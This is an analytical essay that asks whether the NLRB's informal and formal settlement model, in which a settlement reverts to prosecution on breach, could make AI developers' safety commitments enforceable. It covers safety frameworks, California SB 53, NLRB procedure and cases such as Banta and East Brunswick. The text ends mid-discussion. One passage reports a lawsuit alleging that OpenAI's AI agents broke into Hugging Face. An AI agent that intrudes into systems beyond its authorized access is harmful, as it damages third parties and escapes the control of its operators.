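# Informal and formal labor settlements as a model for AI developers' safety commitments

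## What would it mean for a safety promise to revert on breach?

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have publicly promised safety measures, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. For most of that time no law required these promises, and a company that broke one risked little beyond bad publicity.

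When a regional office of the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or the Board) finds merit in a charge that an employer has broken the law, it often holds off prosecuting in exchange for the employer's promise to put things right. If the employer breaks that promise, the office can prosecute after all. Could AI developers' safety commitments work the same way, with an informal agreement that gives way to enforcement on breach and a binding one for harder cases?

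### What developers promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires the developer to make. The best-known early set dates from July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, summarizes them as including "red-teaming", in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities. For instance, a developer might check before release whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. Ee and O'Brien also noted that the commitments did not specify how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts could test the final version. Any scheme that depends on identifying a breach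 would have to specify these things so that someone could tell whether a promise had been kept.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies. Most of the twelve set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

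The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky called promises of this kind "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that such a commitment requires mitigations Y if a model has capability X, and that people can agree on this without agreeing on how soon X will arrive. This form also makes enforcement easier because it specifies a trigger and a duty, but not everything in a framework takes this form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes between frameworks as a tool for a company's own learning, where discretionary wording and deferred decisions may be appropriate, and frameworks as a list of specific commitments that regulators, investors and the public can check. Reversion only makes sense for the second kind, because a company that says it "may" pause development if necessary has promised almost nothing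 that it could breach.

### What the labor board does

The NLRB is the federal agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on the right to organize in private workplaces. Its two statutory functions are to resolve allegations of unfair labor practices and to determine whether a group of employees wants a union to represent it (NLRB, 2025). Only the first matters for the comparison with AI. An unfair labor practice is conduct by an employer or union that the Act forbids, such as firing someone for supporting a union. The agency's General Counsel prosecutes these cases through regional offices, an administrative law judge hears them, and the Board's members decide them. The General Counsel also guides how the regional offices settle cases. In 2025, for example, Acting General Counsel William Cowen gave them new guidance in a memorandum that warned against letting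 "remedial enthusiasm" get in the way of a prompt and fair resolution.

A settlement is an agreement that resolves a case without a full trial. More than 90% of unfair labor practice cases with merit settle at some point, either with the agency or privately between the parties, according to *Facilitate settlements*, the National Labor Relations Board's public explanation of the process. Settlements with the agency can be informal or formal. In an informal settlement, the Regional Director, the head of the regional office, approves the terms, no formal complaint follows, and the case closes once the employer has fully complied. Formal settlements are much less common, and the agency typically seeks one when the accused party has a history of violations. The Board itself approves a written stipulation, which leads to a Board order and often a court judgment.

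Suppose an employer fires two workers for handing out union leaflets. The workers file a charge, and the regional office finds merit in it. The employer signs an informal settlement to reinstate both with back pay, so the Regional Director issues no complaint. Then the employer takes back only one. Under the federal rule on settlements, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reprints, the Regional Director "may determine to institute formal proceedings."

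"Reversion" here means that step, the return on breach to the legal position that the agreement had put on hold. The authority had agreed not to pursue the accusation about the two firings as long as the employer kept its word. Unlike a fine for breaking a promise, reversion makes the employer answer again for the original firings, roughly as if it had never signed. The return is not automatic, because the rule uses the word "may," which leaves the decision to the Regional Director.

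### The two arrangements side by side

| | Informal labor settlement | Formal labor settlement | AI developer's safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | An employer or union facing a charge | An employer or union facing a charge, often with past violations | A frontier developer, usually facing no charge |
| To whom | The Regional Director and, normally, whoever filed the charge | The Board | The public, sometimes at a government's invitation |
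| What goes on hold | The complaint and the hearing | Nothing; a Board order settles the matter | Nothing |
| What happens on breach | The Regional Director may start formal proceedings | A court can enforce the order | No set consequence in most places; a possible penalty in California |
| Who can compel performance | Nobody directly, as there is no order | The courts, at the Board's request | Usually nobody |

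The formal labor settlements in the table are binding and the AI commitments are not, but informal settlements are not backed by an order either. Their force comes almost entirely from the complaint that the employer avoided by signing. An AI commitment could also have force without an order if breaking it exposed the developer to something equally unwelcome.

At present, a safety promise has very little to revert to. A labor settlement resolves an allegation that somebody broke an existing law, but developers make most safety commitments before anyone has alleged anything, and often where no law covers the conduct. If a developer promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons and then releases it untested, reversion would reward the breach, because the developer was free to release the model untested before it made the promise. A labor-style agreement with an AI developer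 therefore needs a legal claim that exists independently of the promise, or a substitute that the parties create.

### Where a claim might already exist

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) supplies part of the answer. The law, which the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. These companies can no longer choose whether to have a framework, though they still choose much of what goes in it.

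In principle, the Attorney General could treat such a violation much as a Regional Director treats a labor charge, and hold off suing in return for specific promises. The fit is imperfect because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days, while an employer's changes to a proposed labor settlement need the Regional Director's approval. A suspended claim also can deter a developer only as much as the claim itself would, and $1 million is not much to a company with revenue in the billions.

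New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, but also reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. In September 2026, a federal duty of care for AI companies was still only a Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. It could create a national claim to suspend while removing the state claims that exist now.

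General consumer law is another candidate. Four days after the 2023 White House announcement, a law-firm commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, could already enforce the commitments. If that is right, a broken promise can have legal consequences without a new AI statute. The sequence still differs from the labor one, because a claim that a company's promise deceived the public depends on that promise, whereas the fired workers had a claim before their employer promised anything.

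One pending case is much closer to the labor pattern. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive and wants a judge to order changes (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the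 surrender of any resulting profits, and binding orders. The court has not yet ruled. But unlike most safety commitments, OpenAI's promises are now the subject of a lawsuit, brought under existing law by an accuser with the power to sue, so a settlement could put real claims on hold.

### Earlier calls for enforceable promises

No published proposal appears to apply the NLRB's settlement model to AI developers, so the comparison is only an analogy for now. Many writers have argued more generally that safety promises need enforcement, and some of their arguments resemble parts of the model.

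*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential paper, considered self-regulation with certification, regulators with powers to detect and penalize violations, and licenses to develop or release models. It judged that self-regulation alone "will likely be insufficient" but could lay the groundwork for formal rules. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes replacing the companies' self-written frameworks with common thresholds, fixed actions for each level of risk, and an independent body able to impose fines or withhold licenses. Such a body would be useful to a labor-style scheme because it could hold the claim that an agreement suspends. But the paper proposes phasing in full regulation, ending with the same binding rules for every covered developer, rather than offering each developer a lighter agreement that it would lose on breach.

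These proposals respond to the complaint that developers control too much of the process. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that the labs design their commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the result unilaterally, and that they don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. The last point is now too strong for California, where a large developer may have to defend its compliance in court. The others are harder to dispute. For instance, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Compliance is also hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks,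 partly because most frameworks are recent and little information is public.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford is more sympathetic to voluntary promises. Wildeford points out that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators wrote them into law, and that a practice most of an industry follows can become the standard by which courts judge negligence. A pledge can thus gradually acquire legal weight. Wildeford also concedes that companies can withdraw whenever they like and that competition pushes them to do so, and draws a comparison with labor law, which stops employers from undercutting one another on worker protections. Of these writers, Wildeford comes closest to the labor analogy, but the comparison concerns the substance of labor law rather than how the NLRB settles cases.

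The closest precursor in structure is a game theory paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which models developers in a race who can agree beforehand to act safely in every round. The agreement stands only if all of them accept it. If a developer signs and then acts unsafely, the partner who kept the agreement or an outside institution such as the European Union may punish it. Developers who refuse to sign can take the same risks without punishment, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe behavior.

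As in a labor settlement, the developer in the model first consents to the agreement, which is then enforced. But an employer that refuses a settlement faces a complaint and a hearing, while a developer that refuses the agreement is no worse off than before. The same is true of most real developers asked to make a voluntary commitment.

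## How do the NLRB's two kinds of settlement work?

An employer that rejects a settlement faces a prosecution it will probably lose. The NLRB won 91.9% of the unfair labor practice cases it litigated in fiscal year 2023, according to a memorandum by its General Counsel at the time (Abruzzo, 2024, *Report on the Midwinter Meeting*). Informal and formal settlements both end the prosecution early, but at different points.

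### From charge to court judgment

The two workers fired for handing out union leaflets cannot sue their employer under the National Labor Relations Act, because the Act gives private parties no right to bring their own cases, according to the NLRB's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025. Instead, they sign a written charge and file it with the regional office. A member of the field staff then interviews witnesses and asks the employer for its side, following the procedure in *Unfair Labor Practice Cases Under Section 10 (a) to (i)*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

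If the Regional Director finds no merit in the charge, the workers can withdraw it. If they refuse, the Director dismisses it, and they have 14 days to appeal to the General Counsel. If the Director finds merit, he or she normally offers the employer a settlement. The regional stage took an average of 124 days in fiscal 2023.

When settlement efforts fail, the Regional Director issues a complaint, a formal accusation that sets out the alleged facts and comes with a notice of hearing. The employer has 14 days to answer. An administrative law judge then hears the case, and the agency's lawyer has to prove the violation. Abruzzo reported an average wait of 189 days between complaint and hearing, and judges took another 141 days after the hearing closed to issue a decision. If nobody objects, the judge's recommended order becomes the Board's order. Otherwise, the Board reviews the whole record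 and can adopt, change or reject the recommendation. In the leaflet case, the order would tell the employer to stop punishing union activity, take both workers back and pay their lost wages.

An employer that ignores a Board order faces no penalty until the Board petitions a federal court of appeals under section 10(e) of the Act and the court enters a judgment enforcing the order. The court first reviews the record, and it may modify the order, set it aside or send the case back to the Board. An employer that disobeys the judgment is in contempt of court, and the court can impose sanctions.

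An informal settlement usually resolves a case before the complaint, while a formal one takes it directly from the complaint to the Board's order.

### Informal settlements

Regional staff write the first draft on the agency's standard form. The NLRB's *Casehandling Manual* (2024) requires them to ask the charging party (whoever filed the charge) to suggest terms before they show the employer anything. The form limits the agreement to the case at hand, and if no complaint exists yet, the text must also describe the allegations it settles. The employer therefore knows from the start which allegations would be revived if the settlement failed.

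The remedy normally follows what the Board would order in a similar case, though the agency will accept less. Under the 2024 manual, regions were to seek at least full back pay. *Seeking Remedial Relief in Settlement Agreements and Formal Compliance Cases* (Cowen, 2025) gave Regional Directors more discretion. They now generally need authorization from headquarters only if a settlement provides less than 80% of what the agency could reasonably expect to recover by fully litigating the case.

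The employer must also post a notice, normally for 60 consecutive days, that explains employees' rights and what the employer has agreed to do. An employer that usually communicates with employees by email must also email them the notice. The NLRB cannot force the employer to confess in the notice, because the Supreme Court ruled that out in 1941 in *NLRB v. Express Publishing*. The NLRB therefore does not let its staff require wording such as "We violated the law when we fired John Smith," or even a promise not to fire anyone for union activity "again," because "again" implies guilt.

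The Regional Director can approve a settlement even if the charging party refuses to sign it, after giving that party written reasons and seven days to object. The agency calls this a unilateral settlement. The charging party can then appeal to the General Counsel, and the region normally waits for the result before telling the employer to carry out the terms. Few appeals of any kind succeed. In fiscal 2023 the General Counsel's office received 783 appeals and sustained 24.

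Before closing the case, the Regional Director obtains proof that the employer has complied. The case then stays closed only as long as the employer keeps observing the terms, a condition stated in the closing letter. If the employer stops complying and the Director prosecutes, a default clause may let the Board treat the original allegations as admitted.

In urgent cases, the NLRB may win a temporary court injunction against the employer before settling. The injunction would lapse when the Board finally disposed of the case, so the NLRB tells its regional offices not to withdraw the complaint until the employer has done everything it promised. Until then, the employer remains under a court order even though its settlement is informal.

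After the agency issues a complaint, it favors a formal settlement, but the Regional Director may still accept an informal one and withdraw the complaint. Of the 1,225 informal settlements that Abruzzo counted for fiscal 2023, 385 came after a complaint.

### Formal settlements

A formal settlement requires a complaint, so the region issues one if it has not already. In the stipulation, the employer gives up its right to a hearing and agrees that the Board may issue an order on the stated terms. It also lists the exact back pay for each worker. The order requires the employer to swear within 21 days that it has complied.

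The employer ordinarily also consents to a court judgment, which saves the Board from having to litigate for enforcement later. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, if the employer then disobeys the settlement, the Board can ask the court to hold the employer in contempt. If the settlement provides only for a Board order, the Board must first petition the court to enforce the order.

In a formal settlement, an employer that consents to a court judgment can include a non-admission clause, which states that it does not admit to breaking the law. If the employer does not consent to a judgment, the NLRB requires it to admit the violations, partly because a denial could cast doubt on whether a court would enforce the order.

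The rules for informal settlements are looser and have changed recently. The 2024 manual made non-admission clauses the exception. Cowen later allowed them, especially before a region has done much to prepare for trial. He told regions not to give them to repeat violators except in extraordinary circumstances. The current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, confirmed that this guidance still applies (Carey, 2026, *Case Handling Guidance*). Neither kind of settlement allows a non-admission clause in the notice that employees read.

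Besides a history of violations, the manual's reasons for choosing a formal settlement include a likelihood that the violations will recur or spread, continuing violence, and back pay in installments over a long period. Cowen adds that when regions decide whether a company is a repeat violator, they should consider not just the number of past violations but also how serious they were, how much time passed between them, and how many of the company's facilities they involved.

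An order is useful against such employers because it stays in force after they comply. Suppose the employer in the leaflet case takes both workers back, pays them, and two years later fires a third for the same reason. If a court judgment forbids firing people for union activity, the Board can ask the court directly to hold the employer in contempt. After an informal settlement, the agency would have to start or restart a prosecution. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an order that still applied to the next model after the company had fixed the problem with the current one.

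Formal settlements take longer to approve. If the charging party agrees to the terms, the Regional Director approves the stipulation on the General Counsel's behalf and sends it to the Board. If the charging party does not agree, the General Counsel must review the stipulation first, and the charging party can object again before the Board. If the Board rejects the stipulation, the case returns to where it was before the parties signed.

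All of this depends on a Board that can act. The Board lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to decide cases, at the end of January 2025 and lacked one for most of the rest of the fiscal year. According to the NLRB, it issued 86 decisions in contested cases that year, 67% fewer than the year before, while the regional offices largely carried on as normal. Three Board members, enough for a quorum, signed the NLRB's *Strategic Plan FY 2026* (2026) in March 2026. An AI scheme that needed a politically appointed board to approve its binding agreements could stall in the same way.

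The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles unfair labor practices in federal government workplaces, uses the same two tiers. Its Regional Directors approve informal settlements, while formal ones need the Authority's approval and lead to an order.

### Why a signatory cannot simply withdraw

After an employer signs a formal settlement, the Board can take weeks or months to approve it. The George Banta Company, a Wisconsin printer, argued that it could withdraw during that time because its signature was only an offer to the Board. In contract law, someone who makes an offer can generally withdraw it until the other side accepts.

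The dispute began in April 1977, when Banta imposed its own terms during contract negotiations and its workers went on strike. The Regional Director issued a complaint and obtained permission to seek an injunction. In July, Banta signed a formal settlement in which it agreed to restore most of the old terms. The union objected that the settlement left out cost-of-living adjustments but signed in October, and the strikers went back to work. Twelve days later, the union filed new charges accusing Banta of discriminating against the strikers. Banta then told the Board that it was withdrawing from the settlement.

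A federal appeals court held that Banta could not withdraw from the settlement while it awaited the Board's approval. Hall (1979), in *George Banta Company, Inc., Banta Division v. National Labor Relations Board*, wrote for the majority that Banta had misunderstood the separate roles of the General Counsel and the Board. The General Counsel decides whether to prosecute, and had already given up the hearing in exchange for Banta's signature. The Board's later approval exists to protect the public interest, not to give the employer time to reconsider. If employers could withdraw at that stage, some would sign only to gain time. Banta had also already benefited from the settlement, since the agency had not sought the injunction and the strike had ended.

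Judge Albert Bryan dissented, arguing that the General Counsel had failed Banta first. The stipulation allowed the Board to enter its order "forthwith", yet the General Counsel took two months to approve it while the strike went on. The majority found the delay reasonable because the union's objections deserved proper consideration, and left open whether a worse delay or a change in circumstances could justify withdrawal.

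The Board can still reject a settlement that the employer can no longer leave. Hall accepted this imbalance because the agency has a duty to the public that the employer does not, and noted that other courts had ruled the same way on Federal Trade Commission settlements. The NLRB now instructs regions not to let an employer withdraw, except in unusual circumstances, once the Regional Director or General Counsel has approved the stipulation. Frontier AI developers are much freer to withdraw from their commitments, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its pause commitment.

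### Private agreements, the weakest and most common form

The employer and the charging party can also settle between themselves, which the NLRB calls a non-Board adjustment. The charging party asks to withdraw the charge, and the Regional Director decides whether to allow it. Under a 1987 Board decision, *Independent Stave*, the Director considers whether the terms are reasonable given the allegations and the risks of litigation, whether everyone affected has agreed, whether there was any fraud or coercion, and whether the employer has a record of violations or broken settlements.

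Once the charge is withdrawn, the NLRB does not police the agreement. If the employer breaks it, the charging party may have no recourse, because the agency generally does not revive a withdrawn charge after the Act's six-month time limit has passed. A careful Regional Director can prevent this by making the withdrawal conditional. This is a very light form of reversion, in which the charge can come back if the charging party supplies evidence that the employer broke the agreement.

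Most charges never reach the point of settlement, because the agency finds merit in only about two in five. Nearly all of those that do have merit settle, as these figures from Cowen show:

| Fiscal year | Unfair labor practice charges | Found to have merit | Settlement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18,552 | 36.0% | 99.3% |
| 2020 | 15,869 | 35.2% | 96.3% |
| 2021 | 15,081 | 37.9% | 100% |
| 2022 | 17,998 | 41.2% | 96.0% |
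| 2023 | 19,869 | 41.1% | 96.0% |
| 2024 | 21,300 | 39.5% | 96.3% |

These rates are weaker evidence for the two-tier model than they look, because they count signed agreements whether or not the employer kept them, and most of the agreements are private. For fiscal 2023, Abruzzo reported 4,900 private agreements (non-Board adjustments) and 1,225 informal settlements, so the agency had no continuing responsibility for about 80% of the total.

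Formal settlements are rare. The NLRB's *Analysis of Methods of Disposition of Unfair Labor Practice Cases Closed* counts six in fiscal 2010, against 7,693 informal ones. The informal figure far exceeds the 2023 count, so it probably includes private agreements, which would make the true ratio less extreme. An undated NLRB table, *Remedial Actions Taken in Unfair Labor Practice Cases Closed*, lists 14 cases in which someone posted a notice under a formal settlement and 1,082 under an informal one. That would make formal settlements a little over 1% of the total. These binding settlements may still influence employers who never enter one.

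Current policy favors informal and private settlements even more. In February 2026, Carey told regions to approve informal settlements, and withdrawals of charges based on private ones, whenever the parties agree and the terms are lawful, "irrespective of the allegations". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that some worker advocates worry such settlements favor businesses that break the law. It also found that the NLRB dismissed 34.7% of the charges that unions filed between January 2025 and April 2026, up 14.2 percentage points from 2024. An employer that expects the agency to dismiss a charge has less reason to offer a good settlement.

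## What happens when an employer breaks an informal settlement?

If the employer in the leaflet case takes back only one of the two workers, the regional office can return to the original accusation. How much work that takes depends mainly on whether the informal settlement contains a default clause, in which the employer agrees in advance that the Board may treat the accusation as true if the settlement is broken. The employer can then argue only that it kept the settlement. If there is no such clause, the agency's lawyer has to prove at a hearing that the employer fired the workers for union activity.

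### Setting the settlement aside

When an employer breaks an informal settlement that has no default clause, the Regional Director sets the settlement aside, issues a complaint and prosecutes the case almost as if there had been no settlement. The employer can answer the complaint, call witnesses and win. Lafe Solomon, a former Acting General Counsel, objected to the cost in *Revised Casehandling Instructions Regarding the Use of Default Language in Informal Settlement* (2011). He explained that the agency has often already prepared for a hearing when the employer settles, so after a breach it must pay to prepare again while the workers wait for their remedy.

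The agency can set a settlement aside if the employer breaks it or commits a new violation of the Act. *The Non-Board Settlement Agreement* (Mason, 1981) traces this test to *Wallace Corp. v. NLRB*, a 1944 Supreme Court case. A union had accused the company of sponsoring a rival union. The parties signed two formal settlements and held an election, which the rival union won. The rival union then signed a contract requiring every employee to join it, but it refused to admit some of the first union's supporters and demanded that the company fire all non-members. The company fired 43 people. The Board set the settlements aside and found that the company had dominated the rival union.

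The company argued that the Board had to stick to its own settlement. The Court disagreed, because such a rule would leave the Board powerless when an employer frustrated the purpose of the Act. Lower courts later applied the same test to informal settlements.

The test also protects employers. In 1967 a federal appeals court would not let the Board set aside an informal settlement with Bangor Plastics, because it found that the company had neither broken the agreement nor violated the Act again. The Board has held that a new violation does not count if it is unrelated to the settled matter. According to Mason, a Regional Director can set a settlement aside only within a reasonable time. The Board has never specified how long that is, but it accepted a case in which the new violation came 14 months after the settlement.

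Section 10(b) of the Act sets a different limit, barring a complaint about conduct that took place more than six months before somebody filed a charge. Many breaches happen more than six months after the original conduct, but an employer can't escape a complaint by keeping its promises for six months and then stopping, because the charging party never withdraws the charge after an informal settlement. The charge stays inactive while the employer complies, and if the workers filed it on time, it is still on time when the region revives it.

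Withdrawn charges, which are typical of private agreements, are more vulnerable. Courts have disagreed about when the agency may reinstate one. One federal appeals court allowed it only if the employer had broken the private agreement or committed a related violation, while another left the decision almost entirely to the Regional Director. The Board holds that a Director can revoke a settlement after the six months even if the charge was withdrawn and then reinstated, particularly if the employer's new conduct violates the settlement's terms. The Board reasoned that an employer could otherwise violate the settlement without consequence once the six months were up. An agreement with an AI developer would need similar protection, since a safety promise might have to last much longer than the time limit on the claim it settles.

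### What the default clause does

The standard clause applies to "non-compliance with any of the terms" of the settlement. If the employer breaks one, the procedure is as follows:

1. The Regional Director notifies the employer of the breach and gives it 14 days to put things right.
2. If it does not, the Regional Director issues a complaint containing the original allegations, or reissues the earlier complaint if there was one.
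3. The General Counsel may then ask the Board for a default judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial.
4. The Board treats every allegation in the complaint as admitted. The employer has given up its right to answer them and may dispute only whether it broke the settlement.
5. The Board may order a full remedy for the original violations, and a federal appeals court may enforce that order without hearing from the employer.

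The clause gives the Regional Director less choice than the federal rule on settlements does, because it says the Director "will", not "may", issue a complaint after a breach. The General Counsel can still decide not to seek a default judgment.

A settlement can contain both a default clause and a non-admission clause. An employer could therefore sign without admitting anything, but if it broke the settlement, the Board could later find, without a trial, that the employer had broken the law.

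The clause removes the trial over the original violation, but there may still be one over the breach. In *Village Plumbing & Heating NY Inc*, Murphy, Prouty and Mayer (2026) split two to one over such a case. In May 2023 a Regional Director approved a settlement that required a New York plumbing company to take back two workers and offer jobs to two applicants. That November, after their union told the company they were coming, all four reported for work and the company turned them away. It later said that it gave out assignments the night before and had no work that day. It also said that the four came without tools, refused to leave current phone numbers, swore at staff and said they would never work there.

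The General Counsel asked for a default judgment, which required her to show that there was no real dispute about the facts of the breach. The majority found a real dispute, because the four might have lost their right to the jobs through serious misconduct. It sent the case to a judge for a hearing limited to whether the company had complied with the settlement. The majority did rule out a decline in business, which the Board does not accept as an excuse for breaking a settlement. Prouty argued in dissent that the company had plainly broken its promise before any of the alleged misconduct, since it knew when the four would arrive and never told them to come at another time or to bring tools.

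Almost three years after the Regional Director approved the settlement, nobody had yet decided whether the company had broken it. A dispute over whether an AI developer had properly run a promised test could take just as long, unless the agreement defined the test precisely enough to leave little to argue about.

### An email instead of a text message

The words "any of the terms" also cover trivial breaches. In 2020 the Board enforced a default clause over a trivial breach by a waxing salon in East Brunswick, New Jersey. In November 2016 the General Counsel had accused the salon of firing Kellie Meagan Zambrano for discussing working conditions with her coworkers, among other violations. The salon signed an informal settlement the next month without admitting anything.

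The salon was slow to comply. By February 2017 the regional office had received nothing, and its compliance officer threatened to recommend revoking the settlement. Zambrano's money arrived in March. On April 7 a manager read the notice about employees' rights aloud at a staff meeting and emailed it to the staff with the meeting notes. The compliance officer read it to them again in June. A week later she reminded the salon that it also had to send the notice by text message and gave it until the end of that week, but the salon never sent the text.

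Thirteen months later, the Regional Director reissued the complaint and the General Counsel asked for a default judgment. They alleged that the salon had also failed to clear two employees' records and return its compliance forms. The salon then sent evidence that it had done both, so the Board relied only on the missing text message when it ruled in May 2020. The Board found all the original allegations true and ordered a full remedy.

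| | What the settlement required | What the salon did | What the Board ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambrano's pay | $20,000 | Paid it | All her losses, less what the salon had paid |
| Zambrano's job | Nothing, as she had declined to return | Nothing | An offer of her old job |
| Notice to employees | Post it, read it aloud and text it | Posted it, read it aloud and emailed it | Post it, read it aloud and text it |
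| Coworker's final warning | Withdraw it | Removed it from her file | Remove it from her file |
| Handbook rules against complaining | Withdraw them | Did not prove that it had | Withdraw them |

The Board did not require the salon to repeat anything it had already done, but it reopened the question of how much Zambrano was owed. It was unsure whether $20,000 covered all her losses and left the amount to be decided at a later stage, when her job-search costs and any extra tax would be added.

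In *East Brunswick European Wax Center, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2022), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the order. The court accepted that the settlement called for a text message and that the salon had agreed to be held in default if it broke any term. It then turned to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the Restatement, if a contract makes full performance a condition, doing nearly everything is not enough. However, a court may excuse a missed condition if enforcing it would cause a "disproportionate forfeiture", a loss far greater than the condition was worth to the other side. This exception does not apply if the condition was material, meaning important to what the parties were exchanging.

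The court found no sign that texting the notice mattered to anybody. The settlement gave no reason for it, and the Board's own lawyer could not give one at oral argument. Zambrano had told the salon that email was the best way to reach her. The agency had also been inconsistent. In one letter it asked the salon only to distribute the notice "electronically", and it left electronic notice out of several later messages listing what remained to be done. The salon, meanwhile, stood to lose the whole benefit of a settlement it had otherwise carried out. The court concluded that the Board should not have found a default.

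The court also objected to the remedy. Under a 1940 Supreme Court decision, *Republic Steel Corp. v. NLRB*, the Board may repair the harm from a violation but may not punish the violator. The Board had ordered the salon to offer Zambrano a job she had declined and to pay her more than the sum everyone had agreed on, although the missing text message had harmed no employee. The court held that this was punishment. It distinguished earlier cases in which the Board had imposed a full remedy on employers that never posted the notice, never paid the back pay, or ignored their settlements altogether.

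The Board had argued that the salon could not raise any of this, because the default clause let it contest only whether it had complied. The Board also pointed out that the salon had claimed full compliance without mentioning forfeiture or punishment. The court replied that deciding whether a party is in "default" includes deciding whether it has done enough. It added that default judgments need closer scrutiny than ordinary ones, because the Board accepts one side's accusations without testing them. The court also did not defer to the Board's reading of the settlement, since deciding whether somebody has broken a contract takes no special expertise in labor law.

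The decision is somewhat generous to the salon. The salon had a clear written warning and could have sent the text in minutes. The court also wrote that the salon had complied with everything else, although the Board had seen no proof that it had withdrawn the handbook rules, and the region never pressed the point. Still, the Board's remedy is hard to defend, because an order to send the text message would have repaired the breach. In the same motion that sought a full remedy, the General Counsel had even asked for an order making the salon fulfill its remaining promises. An AI agreement that revived a regulator's entire claim over "any" breach would invite the same objection if a developer delivered a complete test report in the wrong format.

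### A letter posted next to the notice

The Board had relied partly on an earlier case about a stainless steel plant in Calvert, Alabama, but the court found that case different. In April 2012 the plant's owner, later called Outokumpu, settled charges that it had spied on union supporters, threatened employees and disciplined two of them for talking about the union at work. It withdrew the discipline and the rule behind it, and posted the required notice for 60 days. But it also emailed employees its own letter and kept a copy on the main bulletin board near the notice.

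The letter blamed the union for delaying an election among the employees, said the company believed it had broken no laws, and pointed out that it had not had to pay any fines. It also gave the impression that posting the notice was all the company had agreed to do. The regional office asked the company to post the notice for another 60 days with a correction. When the company refused, the office offered to drop the correction for the time being if the company posted the original notice again, but the company refused that too.

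The NLRB first denied a default judgment, in 2015, because the two sides disputed whether the letter breached the settlement. A judge then ruled that it did. In *Outokumpu Stainless USA, LLC f/k/a Thyssenkrupp Stainless USA, LLC* (Miscimarra, Pearce and McFerran, 2017), Pearce and McFerran formed a majority and granted the default judgment, although Miscimarra disagreed. The settlement did not mention side letters, but the Board had treated very similar ones as breaches for decades, and the majority read the agreement in light of those decisions. They also held that a promise to post an agreed notice includes a promise not to undermine that notice.

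Miscimarra, the Board's chairman, agreed that the letter justified setting the settlement aside. But he would not have allowed a default judgment, because the company had done everything the agreement expressly required. He thought the General Counsel should have had to prove the spying and the threats at a hearing. The majority answered that this would mean starting again from the beginning in a case the parties had resolved. The company would have had a real chance of winning under Miscimarra's approach, in which the breach only allowed the region to set the settlement aside, but it had none under the majority's, in which the breach triggered the default clause.

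The majority had less support from precedent than its opinion suggests. It relied partly on the Board's 1966 ruling against Bangor Plastics, which an appeals court refused to enforce the following year. However, another appeals court enforced the *Outokumpu* order in 2019.

In *East Brunswick*, the court distinguished the two cases in a footnote, observing that Outokumpu's letter had detracted from the effectiveness of the notice. The salon's employees heard the notice twice and received it in writing, so they got the information the settlement was supposed to give them. At the steel plant, employees who read the notice also read that it was more or less a formality. Outokumpu's refusal of two easy chances to fix the problem is a weaker distinction, because the salon had ignored a reminder that would have been even easier to act on.

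### A new violation after the case has closed

An employer can also break a settlement after completing every task the settlement lists. *Pacific Bell Telephone Company d/b/a AT&T California* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026) concerns a telephone company that had been slow to give its union information the union was entitled to. In a settlement approved on November 28, 2022, the company agreed to post and email a notice, train its managers, and not violate the Act again in any "like or related manner". It posted the notice and trained the managers, and the Regional Director closed the case in February 2023.

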